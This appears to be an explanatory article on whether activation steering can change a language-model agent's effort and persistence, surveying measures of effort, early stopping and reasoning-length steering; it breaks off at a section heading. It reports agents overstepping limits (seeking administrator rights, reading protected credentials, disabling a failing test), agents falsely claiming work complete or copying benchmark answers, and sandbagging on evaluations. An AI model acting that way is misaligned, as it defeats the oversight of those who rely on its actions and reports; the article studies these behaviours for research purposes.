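# Can activation steering change how much effort and persistence a model agent puts into a task?

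## What are effort and persistence in a model agent, and what is activation steering?

Activation steering is a method for changing a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes internally while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). Researchers have used it to make models refuse more or fewer requests and to change their tone. It is less clear whether it can also change how much work a model puts into a task. This matters most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop, choosing actions such as running a command or editing a file and reading the results, until they stop or something stops them. An agent that gives up early leaves work undone, while one that never gives up can use up its budget or damage the system it works on.

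### Four meanings of "effort"

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the source code and runs the test, which fails. Two more edits also fail. The agent may then try a slight variation of the same edit, check whether the bug is where it had been looking, switch off the test, or report that the bug is fixed.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run that went badly in more than one of these ways. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was given a repair task in a Python library, but the source folder was read-only and owned by the administrator account. By the fifth step, the agent had failed to edit the code, checked who owned the folder, and been refused a change to the permissions. Only a person with higher privileges could restore access, but the agent retried the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, tried to read protected credentials,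 edited a throwaway copy of the code and disabled the failing test. It stopped when its budget of 80 steps ran out.

Whether that agent made a great effort depends on what one counts, and there are at least four candidates.

One measure of effort is how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model writes to reason through a problem before it acts or answers. Another is the number of actions the agent takes before it stops. Persistence means continuing after an obstacle or failure, so it relates mostly to this second measure, but a count of actions captures it only roughly. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) breaks persistence into willingness to retry, variation of strategy and reluctance to hand the problem to someone else. It measures persistence by the number of turns the agent takes, however, so an agent can score well by repeating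 one useless command five times.

Thoroughness, by contrast, means covering every part of the task and verifying the result. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long programming jobs, successful runs differed from failures mainly in what the agents checked their work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent test suite in a successful run and fixed the bugs it exposed, while Gemini 4 Argon, in a failing run, tested its work only against one existing program. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a comparison of coding agents on identical tasks, likewise found more consistent success among agents that gather context before editing and validate more.

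The last candidate is performance relative to ability. A model that solves 40 tasks out of 100 may be at its limit or far below it, and we can't tell which from the score alone. We also need to measure what the same model can do under favourable conditions. Researchers call methods that try to bring out this full ability "elicitation", and the accuracy of any estimate of ability depends on how well those methods work.

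These quantities can change independently of one another. Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing sessions of the same model on the same task and found that they lasted about equally long (the median ratio of their durations was 1.05), so time spent was almost useless for predicting success. Chen and colleagues point out that a final score cannot distinguish an agent that quits at the first error from one that exhausts its budget, because both fail, although one stopped too early and the other too late. Since an agent can stop too late, more persistence is not always an improvement. In the read-only folder example, it was better to stop at step five and ask for help.

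None of the four implies that the model feels any exertion. An observer can compute the first three from a log of the run, and the fourth from that log plus some comparison runs. Developers already use "effort" without implying feeling. In Anthropic's technical documentation page *How the agent loop works*, effort is a setting with levels from "low" to "max" that "trades latency and token cost for reasoning depth within each response".

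### The agent loop and the residual stream

That page also describes the loop. The model receives a prompt and a list of available tools, and replies with text, tool calls, or both. Software around the model carries out the calls and feeds the results back, and the model replies again. Each round trip is a turn. In Anthropic's example, the request is to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next reply contains only text, so the loop ends.

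Unless the operator has capped the number of turns or the cost, the loop runs until the model produces a reply with no tool call. The software has no separate mechanism for giving up, and it does not check that the work is complete. "I have fixed the bug", "I cannot fix this" and "Could you give me write access?" all end the loop in the same way. Whether the agent persists or stops therefore depends on which tokens the model produces next, so an intervention that changes those tokens could in principle make the agent continue for longer or stop sooner.

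The model produces its tokens one at a time. For each token in the text so far, it starts from a list of numbers representing that token and passes the list up through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes something from the list and adds the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write this (leaving out some rescaling) as

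h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_ℓ is the list after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the information at a single token. The running sum is called the residual stream. In Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, the model Yap studied, it holds 2,048 numbers per token and passes through 40 layers.

Every component reads from this sum and adds to it, so an operator can add a vector to it too. A vector added at layer 20 becomes part of the input to layer 21 and all later layers, and through attention it also affects later tokens. In an agent, if the altered activations lead to a different command, the result of that command enters the text the model reads on its next turn and stays there even if the operator switches the steering off.

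### Making a steering vector and applying it

To find a direction for a behaviour, researchers usually start by collecting text in which the model shows it and text in which the model does not, or shows the opposite. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a pair of instructions for a trait close to thoroughness. One tells the model to answer questions as someone who values being "thorough, organized, reliable, and attentive to detail", the other as someone disorganized and careless. The questions ask for a yes or no about the model's attitude to diligence, so a vector built from them might capture how a diligent character talks about itself, which may differ from how a diligent agent works.

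The researcher then runs the model on all the examples, records the activations at one layer, averages them within each group and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging helps because much of what is peculiar to single examples cancels out, while whatever differs consistently between the groups remains. That remainder includes any accidental difference between the groups, which is why the choice of examples matters so much. While the model runs on new text, the researcher adds the vector to its activations at the chosen layer:

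h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, or dose. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied this method to the choice of whether to call a tool in two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They took activations from just before the model began to reason, grouped them by whether it went on to call a tool, and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. Adding or subtracting this difference reversed the choice in some of the held-out cases, though the share varied widely between settings. In most settings it also made the reasoning longer. The intervention therefore changed two of the four quantities, and the researchers had to measure each separately.

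One of their examples shows that an extra action isn't always useful. A user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music, but when steered towards tool calls, it sets the volume to 100.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two runs in which an agent kept going gave the activations (4, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 3), with the mean (3, 1, 2). Two runs in which it gave up gave (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), with the mean (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (2, 1, 2). On a new task, the model's activation is h = (3, 4, 4). The dot product, h·v, measures how much of v this activation contains. It is the sum of the products of the matching entries, 3×2 + 4×1 + 4×2 = 18.

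| Operation | Resulting activation | Dot product with v |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (3, 4, 4) | 18 |
| Add v with α = 1 | (5, 5, 6) | 27 |
| Add v with α = 2 | (7, 6, 8) | 36 |
| Add v with α = −1 | (1, 3, 2) | 9 |
| Remove v by projection | (−1, 2, 0) | 0 |

The last row shows a different operation. Adding v with a negative α moves every activation by the same amount, whatever it contained before. Projection removes exactly as much of the direction as is present:

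h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

The term ‖v‖² is the dot product of v with itself, here 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. Since 18/9 = 2, the formula subtracts 2v and leaves (−1, 2, 0), which has no component along v. Researchers remove a direction to test whether a behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour changes, the direction probably contributed to it. Barez and colleagues caution that even if nothing changes, the model may still use the information the direction represents, because it can also hold that information elsewhere.

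A value of α is meaningful only relative to the size of the activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of 4, 8 and 12 in most settings but 10, 20 and 30 in one where the activations were much larger. A higher α also does not always produce more of the behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, building each vector from 200 examples at layer 15. As α increased, expression of the intended trait rose at first and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. This is a particular problem for research on effort, because a model that has begun to ramble also produces long output, which could be mistaken for effort.

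### Probes and features

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts a property from them. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds the products, usually with a constant, much as in the last column of the table. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe of Esakkiraja and colleagues predicted whether the model would call a tool. In every combination of model and benchmark, the probe had an over 90% chance of ranking a random case where the model called a tool above a random case where it didn't.

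A probe reads information along a direction in the model's activations, and steering changes the activations along that direction, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Later layers may never use the information the probe detects, or the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property. Yap tested two probes, one for eagerness to use tools and one for appetite for risk, that predicted their traits almost equally well, explaining about 79% of the variance in each. The vector derived from the tool probe made the agent call tools more often, but the vector derived from the risk probe only suppressed what the agent had been doing, without replacing it with another action. A probe that detects low effort would therefore not automatically supply a vector for raising it. Successful steering is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows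 that the direction can influence the behaviour, although the effect may not carry over to other tasks and does not explain how the model normally produces the behaviour.

Both methods so far need a researcher to name a property in advance and find examples of it. A sparse autoencoder works without such labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary:

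h ≈ Dz

The columns of D are the directions, called features, and z lists how strongly each one is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once, so most entries of z are zero for any given token. To interpret a feature, researchers look at the text on which it is most active and propose a label, such as "expressions of doubt". The label is a guess until they test it by steering along the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected.

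### Sandbagging and its lookalikes

A model can perform below its ability for several reasons. One is sandbagging, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) defines as deliberately suppressing demonstrated capability on evaluations. Developers and regulators may rely on such evaluations to decide whether a model is dangerous, so a model that underperforms on purpose would look safer than it is. Three other, more ordinary conditions can produce the same low score.

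The simplest case is inability, where the model lacks the skill and better elicitation will not bring it out. Clinical psychologists use multiple-choice tests to help tell real memory loss from feigned memory loss. A patient who cannot answer will score at chance, but one who scores well below chance must have recognised the right answers in order to avoid them. The test works less well on language models. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when instructed to underperform, favoured certain positions in the list of options, with 31.8% of its answers on option E and 26.1% on option F. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that picks by position will score near chance, as would one that lacks the skill.

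With poor prompting, the model has the skill, but the tester's wording fails to bring it out. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models are sensitive to phrasing and even to the order of examples. A clearer prompt may therefore be enough to bring out the skill.

Ordinary early stopping means that an agent ends a run while required and feasible work remains. Zeng and colleagues often found agents doing this, usually while reporting that the work was complete. A false report of this kind is not evidence that the agent planned to score badly. In several cases, the agent had misread the specification and written tests that repeated the mistake, so the tests passed.

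Sandbagging differs from all three in having a purpose, which scores don't measure directly. Evidence of purpose has to come from elsewhere, for example from a model doing worse only when a high score would have unwelcome consequences, or perhaps from its activations. The purpose may also come from a developer, who can instruct a model to fail a test and could also try to steer it into failing.

### Who can steer a model

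Steering requires access to the activations while the model runs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has that access, which is why much of the published work uses models such as Qwen and Llama. The company that runs a closed model has access too, but its customers ordinarily do not. The controls Anthropic describes for customers are limits on turns and cost, the effort setting and tool permissions, none of which gives access to the activations.

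An operator can apply, adjust or remove steering between requests without changing the model's weights. Ostermann and colleagues list this reversibility as an advantage over retraining, but they also warn that it complicates accountability in deployed systems. Someone who inspected only the weights and the prompt could not tell that the model had been steered.

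## How is an agent's effort measured, and when do agents stop too early?

To show that a steering vector makes an agent work harder, a researcher needs a measure of effort. The log of a run contains several possible measures, such as the number of reasoning tokens, actions or checks, and how the run ended, but each captures only part of the agent's effort.

### What the common measures miss

Reasoning tokens are easy to count when a developer reports them, but a model that reasons less may act more. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at a range of effort settings. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 model calls per task at the low setting and 21.5 with reasoning switched off, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.58 times as much. Switching reasoning off therefore lowered effort as measured by reasoning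 tokens but roughly quadrupled it as measured by model calls.

Longer reasoning does not always contain more work. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) told models to think deeply about coding tasks, and the recorded reasoning grew to about 2.2 times its usual length. A judge model that was not told which prompt each run had received found that hypotheses, evidence gathering and verification typically did not increase.

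The problem with step counts is that many steps come after the agent has already solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step and later tested each version against the benchmark's hidden tests. They define termination lag as the number of steps from the first correct fix to the end of the run. An agent that has a correct fix at step 30 and stops at step 50 has a lag of 20 steps, or 40% of its run. In their main settings, the median lag in successful runs was between 35% and 60% of the run, and about half or more of the extra steps went on verification. Some of that checking is reasonable, since the agent cannot see the hidden tests. But in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. A steering vector that added twenty steps to every run might only be adding steps after the task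 is solved.

Step counts are also hard to compare across models. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions on a shared set of tasks and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, because newer GPT models compress their work into fewer commands. It is safer to compare step counts between runs of the same model.

Counting verification actions is a closer measure of thoroughness, but a plain count doesn't distinguish useful tests from pointless repeats. In Weinberger and Hozez's data, the runs with the most redundant checking cost about 18 times as much as runs with none and succeeded no more often. In the most extreme case, the agent re-ran a test suite six times after it had passed. An agent can also check the wrong thing. On one task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol at its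 highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the output failed the benchmark's own check, which the low-effort run passed.

An agent's solve rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly, shows little about how it worked. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents. The two agents in each pair used different models in the same surrounding software, and their solve rates were within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the agents differed reliably on at least three of six measures of how they worked, including the number of actions and the number of tests run. When the researchers split repeated runs of a single agent into two halves, differences that broad appeared less than 1% of the time.

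A solve rate can also combine two abilities, completing a task and recognizing that it is complete. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored these separately for agents in simulated houses that had to complete a task, such as turning on a lamp, and then report the result. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state almost equally often (40.4% and 39.9% of episodes). However, Doubao-Seed-1.8 also ended with a correct report in 37.1% of episodes, compared with only 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B, which often kept going until its steps ran out.

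### How often agents stop with work left

The most direct evidence that an agent stopped too early is how its run ended, provided someone has specified what the agent still had to do. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) specifies this for 47 simulated cases, each based on a real case in which an advocate helped a patient get care. The agent contacts insurers, clinics and suppliers, gathers facts and permissions, and submits orders or forms. It can take at most 150 actions, and it ends the case by calling a tool named "finish".

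Fourteen models produced 1,974 runs, of which 1,053 did not reach all the required outcomes. In 744 of those (71%), the agent called "finish" with required work unfinished. Only 219 (21%) reached the action limit. Before adding a case to the benchmark, the researchers used a program to confirm that an agent could reach all the required outcomes using permitted actions and information it could obtain. The unfinished work was therefore feasible at the start, although an irreversible mistake could have made it impossible in some runs.

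Agents that finished early had usually started the work, and only 3% of those runs contained no action meant to change the state of the case. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit, whereas the model Inkling reached the limit in 54% of its runs. Raising the limit could therefore help Inkling but would probably not help Gemini.

Agents that stop early often don't report it. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from incomplete runs. The reviewers who labelled the summaries agreed only moderately, so that count is approximate, but it is too high to use an agent's own report as the measure.

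When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a procedural rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. Apparently these models could carry out a long plan but often failed to find one. A route also makes the task easier, so the experiment does not rule out that persistence mattered too. Still, a steering vector that only delays the call to "finish" may do little for an agent that cannot find a useful next step.

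An earlier benchmark, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), has a cruder definition of stopping early. The agent receives a requirements document and an empty folder, and must write a complete Python library, which the researchers then run against the original project's tests. "Early termination" means that the agent calls "finish" in fewer than 100 turns. "Non-finish" means that it never calls "finish" at all, because it halts to wait for a user or runs into a system timeout. Three of the models, all from 2025, behaved very differently over the 104 tasks:

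| Model | Average turns | Early termination | Non-finish | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 70.2 | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 180.7 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

The 100-turn threshold would count a fast, complete run as a failure of persistence. That can't have happened often, since no model passed all the tests on more than five tasks. The non-finish category is harder to interpret. GPT-5 typically set up part of the project and then waited for a user to confirm that it should continue. This would be sensible if a user were present, but there was none, so the project was left unfinished.

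Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, took about a third as many turns as the corresponding model without extended reasoning (70.2 against 212.9). The benchmark's creators suggest that its reasoning leads it to conclude mistakenly that the work is finished, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, a steering vector for longer reasoning, which the next section covers, might not make an agent take more turns. More turns also don't guarantee a better result. Kimi K2 averaged the most turns of any model, 275.1, and passed 22.7% of the tests.

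More recent models still stop early, particularly on long jobs. *SkillHorizon* (2026) reports how much of its allowance an agent had left when it submitted an unsuccessful final answer. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the median unused share rose from 18.1% on the benchmark's 64K workloads to 96.1% on its 1M workloads. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 8.7% to 53.9%. In one document-processing task, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls.

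Some tasks have no natural end, because the agent can always try to improve its score. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on such tasks in research engineering, with time budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent ended 65.6% of the runs itself, at a median of 32% of the budget. It tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not that work had improved its score. To estimate how much the agent could have gained by continuing, the researchers compared these runs with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, on average. They may have differed from the runs that stopped in ways the matching didn't account for, but closer matching gave similar or larger gains.

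The same data show how persistence can distort a comparison of ability. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last in improvement per hour allotted, but first and second in improvement per hour worked.

### When stopping is the right choice

Whether an agent should keep trying depends on what is blocking it. In the run with the read-only source folder, stopping was right because no number of retries could remove the barrier. But a temporary fault, such as a Git command that fails once, clears on retry, so an agent that gives up at the first error abandons a task it could have completed. The first error message may not show which kind of obstacle the agent has met.

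Chen and colleagues put both kinds of obstacle into otherwise solvable repair tasks. For each permanent barrier, they specified which observations and recovery attempts would together be enough to show that the agent needed outside help. They could then mark the step at which it had that evidence, t*, and count the tool calls it made afterwards. With a budget of B steps, the share of the remaining budget that the agent went on to use is

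(tool calls after t*) / (B − t*)

With t* = 5 and B = 80, for example, an agent that makes 15 more calls uses 15/75, or 20%, of what remains.

Across eight models, agents that faced a permanent barrier gathered enough evidence to justify stopping in 98.6% of runs, at step 7.5 on average. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. Every unsafe request the researchers detected under these barriers, such as guessing an administrator password, came after the agent had gathered this evidence.

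Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget to 6.7%. It also caused some agents to give up on temporary faults. In ten runs, the agent handed over an empty patch even though its environment would have recovered after two failed calls. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

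A steering vector that raised persistence everywhere might make an agent give up less often on temporary faults but do more wasted or unsafe work at permanent barriers. An experiment has to include both kinds of obstacle to detect this.

### What effort settings change

Customers can already use a developer's effort setting to change how much an agent does, so that setting is the natural baseline for judging a steering vector meant to increase effort.

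Raising the effort setting usually makes runs longer. Badertdinov and Golubev compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at the low and "xhigh" (extra high) settings. The average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and much of the increase was in exploring and reading files. The share of runs in which the agent reviewed the changes in its working folder after its last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. The number of actions after the last successful edit or passing test did not increase, so the extra actions came earlier in the run.

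Sun and colleagues likewise found that models verified their work more at higher effort settings. They used a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues. All eight models checked more, both on tasks that a model passed at its lowest and highest settings and on tasks that it failed at both, so the extra checking often left the result unchanged. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased.

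Sun and colleagues had to correct the benchmark because models also copied more at higher effort. In the original version, the project's history could contain the official fix, which GPT-5.6 Sol read on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After they removed the history and restricted network access, GPT-5.6 Sol's solve rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. All eight models did worse on the corrected version at their highest settings. GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to look up answers online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh and 9.1% at low, but the restrictions blocked these attempts.

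Searching for an existing answer takes actions, and in the original benchmark it raised the solve rate. A steering study that found more actions and a higher solve rate could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was solving problems more diligently. To rule this out, researchers need to read what the agent did with its extra steps.

Higher effort does not always solve more tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but lost eight it had solved at high. Each setting had only one run per task, and in a separate check with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance, so this is weak evidence that higher effort hurts performance on particular tasks. Someone testing a steering vector with a single run per condition could easily mistake chance reversals like these for an effect of the vector.

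On some tasks, an agent gets full marks even at low effort, so more effort cannot raise its score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two programming tasks at every effort setting. It took 9 turns at low effort and 30 at xhigh on a business-software task, but 65 at low and 46 at high on a drawing program, so a higher setting does not always mean more turns.

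The reasoning setting can matter a lot on harder tasks. In BABA-Bench, lowering it cut the share of Muse Spark 1.2's runs that reached all the outcomes and followed the rules from 44.0% to 17.0%. The share that reached all the outcomes, whether or not they followed the rules, fell by only 8.5 percentage points. This suggests that reasoning helped this model follow the rules more than it helped it persist.

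Agents sometimes need to recognise that there is nothing to do, and more effort hardly helped with this in one study. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports for code that already contained the fix. The agents should have left the code alone, but they made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model. When GPT-5.4 mini's effort was raised through four settings, the share of cases in which it correctly made no edits rose from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

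### How prompts and surrounding software change the work

Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on the same model. When Gloaguen and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini to edit the code to address the issue, it correctly abstained in 36.5% of cases. Telling it to reproduce the bug first and then either fix it or abstain raised the rate to 88.5%. Asking it only to reproduce the bug gave 47.5%, below the 60.5% for the bug report alone, so the agent apparently needed to be told that abstaining could count as success.

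That instruction also made the agent wrongly leave code alone more often when the existing fix was incorrect or incomplete, raising the rate from 77.3% to 93.6%. So a prompt can change how readily an agent acts in general without making it better at telling when to act, and a steering vector could do the same.

Wording can also change how much work an agent does with little effect on the outcome. Weinberger and Hozez, of the company PointFive, asked six open models to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. The models wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens as with the plain prompt, but their success rate was 95.2%, against 96.5% with the plain prompt. The models could already solve most of these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about hard problems with several plausible designs. When asked for great certainty instead, the models ran more checks after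 the tests had passed. Restating the task at greater length had almost no effect on cost, so the extra work came from what the instructions asked for, not the prompt's length.

An agent's measured effort also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the system prompt and tools and decides what the model sees on each turn. With the model, task and prompt held fixed, Weinberger and Hozez found that agents took two to seven times as many turns in Claude Code as in another harness, PI.DEV, with similar success rates. About half of all tool calls in Claude Code ran tests, compared with 22% in PI.DEV. The savings from controlling effort also varied by harness. The same rules for adjusting Claude Sonnet 5's effort during a run cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and about 75% in DeepSeek Harness, where heavy reasoning was the default. A steering effect measured in one harness may likewise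 be larger or smaller in another.

A harness can also restart agents that stop early or limit when they can stop. Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded runs and estimated that starting a fresh run whenever an agent quit, within the original time budget, would add 4.4 points out of 100 on their research-engineering tasks. Restarting whenever the score had stopped improving did no better than simpler policies given equal working time. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a stricter rule that lets an agent end a run only if it can supply evidence that the work is complete. In a small study with artificial tasks, agents starting from incomplete work stopped without sufficient evidence in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller and in none of 66 under the rule.

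## Can steering change how long a model reasons?

Steering can make a model reason for longer or shorter, at least in open models answering self-contained questions. Several research groups showed this in 2025 by editing the activations of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning between two special markers before they answer. Shortening the reasoning usually lowered accuracy, while lengthening it sometimes raised accuracy, usually by a few points, and sometimes lowered it. Most of the questions were mathematical and the models had no tools, so these experiments measured the number of reasoning tokens, not actions or persistence.

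### A direction for reasoning length

*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) first reports that some small models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, gave less accurate answers than average when their reasoning was shortest. This is surprising because easy problems need fewer steps, so the shortest reasoning should go with the most accurate answers. The drop was about 20% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems graded from 1 to 5.

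To find out what controls the length, the researchers had each model solve 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They put responses with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning in one group and those with fewer than 100 in another. They then ran each problem and its reasoning back through the model and averaged the activations over the reasoning tokens, first within each response and then across the group. The steering vector v_ℓ at layer ℓ is the mean for long reasoning minus the mean for short reasoning. They computed one vector after the attention part of each layer and another after the MLP part, and tested the two sets separately.

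In the main test, the researchers added αv_ℓ at every layer at once, with α between −0.08 and 0.08. These strengths are small, but their effects accumulate from layer to layer. When they steered a single layer, they used strengths of −1 and 1, and steering the middle layers had the largest effect.

On 200 GSM8K test problems, raising the steering strength α lengthened the reasoning of all three models. Accuracy rose by about 10% in the 8-billion-parameter model and also improved in the 14-billion-parameter model, but fell by about 10% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Negative strengths shortened the reasoning and lowered accuracy in all three. On 140 of the hardest MATH problems, negative strengths also lowered accuracy, but positive strengths brought no clear benefit, and very long reasoning often made the results worse. The researchers stopped the reasoning on these problems at 16,384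 tokens and made the model answer immediately, so some of the loss may come from reasoning that was cut off before it finished.

They then looked for the parts of the model that produce overly short reasoning. The attention part of a layer consists of many "heads", each of which adds its own output to the residual stream. For each head, the researchers averaged what it added during short reasoning and measured how far this pointed in the short direction. They chose the 2% of heads with the highest scores, which were mostly in the middle layers, and changed the output weights W of each one:

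W ← W(I − v̂v̂ᵀ)

Here v̂ is the vector v_ℓ scaled to length 1, and I is the identity matrix. This is the projection described earlier, applied to the weights instead of the activations, so the head's output never has a component along v̂. The edit removes pushes towards both long and short reasoning, but these heads pushed mostly towards short reasoning. The edit changes only 0.1% of the model's parameters. Its effect varies with the input, because it does nothing on tokens where the head would have added nothing along v̂.

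| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Hardest MATH problems | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 90.80% → 93.50% | 90.25% → 91.15% | +3.5% |
| Llama, 8B | 82.26% → 88.97% | 85.49% → 85.91% | +3.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 79.15% → 83.34% | 75.48% → 74.94% | −6.7% |

The edit helped more on the easy problems than on the hard ones, and it hardly changed the total amount of reasoning. The smallest model became more accurate on GSM8K while reasoning less overall. The edit mainly lengthened responses that had been very short. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the shortest 5% of the 8B model's responses averaged 160 tokens and 82.0% accuracy before the edit, and 305 tokens and 92.8% accuracy after it. The two groups may be responses to different problems, so this comparison may overstate the improvement.

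Part of the benefit also had little to do with reasoning length. The largest gain was on multiple-choice elementary mathematics questions, where the smallest model's accuracy rose from 68.52% to 86.24%. Sun, Yan and Weng read its responses and found that the unedited model sometimes wrote out an answer instead of choosing one of the options.

### Does a model set the length in advance?

The problems that took over 1,000 tokens were probably harder than those that took under 100, so the ThinkEdit vector may partly represent difficulty. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, deliberately based their vectors on problem difficulty. They argue that before a model writes its first reasoning token, it plans how much to reason, and that it plans more reasoning for harder problems.

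They first trained a linear probe on activations from the marker that opens the reasoning, after the model has read the question but before it starts working on it. On held-out MATH problems, the correlation between the predicted and actual number of reasoning tokens was above 0.8 for models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. These activations therefore contain information about how long the reasoning will be, but this doesn't show that the model has planned it. The models reason for longer on harder problems, so a probe that detected only difficulty would also predict length well.

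The researchers then averaged the activations at the same marker for each of the five MATH levels and subtracted the average for the easiest level from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 at the layer where they agreed best (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The vectors for harder levels were also longer, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model spent on those problems. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the size of the activation along a single direction sets how much the model reasons. Some of the agreement between the vectors may come from the method, since the researchers subtracted the same average to get all four.

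To test whether the direction affects length, they averaged the four vectors and added the average at strengths from −0.2 to 0.2, in steps of 0.05. The more negative the strength, the less the model reasoned, and accuracy generally fell too. The final answer, which follows the reasoning, stayed about the same length, so the vector did not simply make the model terse.

Moderate positive strengths improved accuracy slightly. Across five models, the gains were 0.13 to 0.62 percentage points on MATH-500 and 1.25 to 5.83 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition for high-school students. The largest gain, from 61.25% to 67.08% for DeepSeek's 14B Qwen model, amounts to fewer than two problems, because the AIME has only 30 a year. Stronger steering brought no further improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy.

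The researchers also examined how the vector changes the length of the reasoning. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. Negative steering raised the score of the token that closes the reasoning, and positive steering lowered it. Steering changed this token's score much more than it changed the scores of randomly chosen tokens or of the token that ends the whole text.

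So the vector works at least partly by making the model stop reasoning earlier or later. This complicates claims about effort, because a model that is less likely to end its reasoning will write more whether or not it has anything useful to add. The vector also changed the scores of words associated with reasoning, so delayed stopping may not be the whole explanation.

The experiment gives good evidence that this direction influences reasoning length, but weaker evidence that models plan that length. A model might instead determine at each token whether to continue, based partly on how difficult the problem appears. Most of the models tested belong to the Qwen family, so the result may not hold for other models.

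### Why examples should match in length

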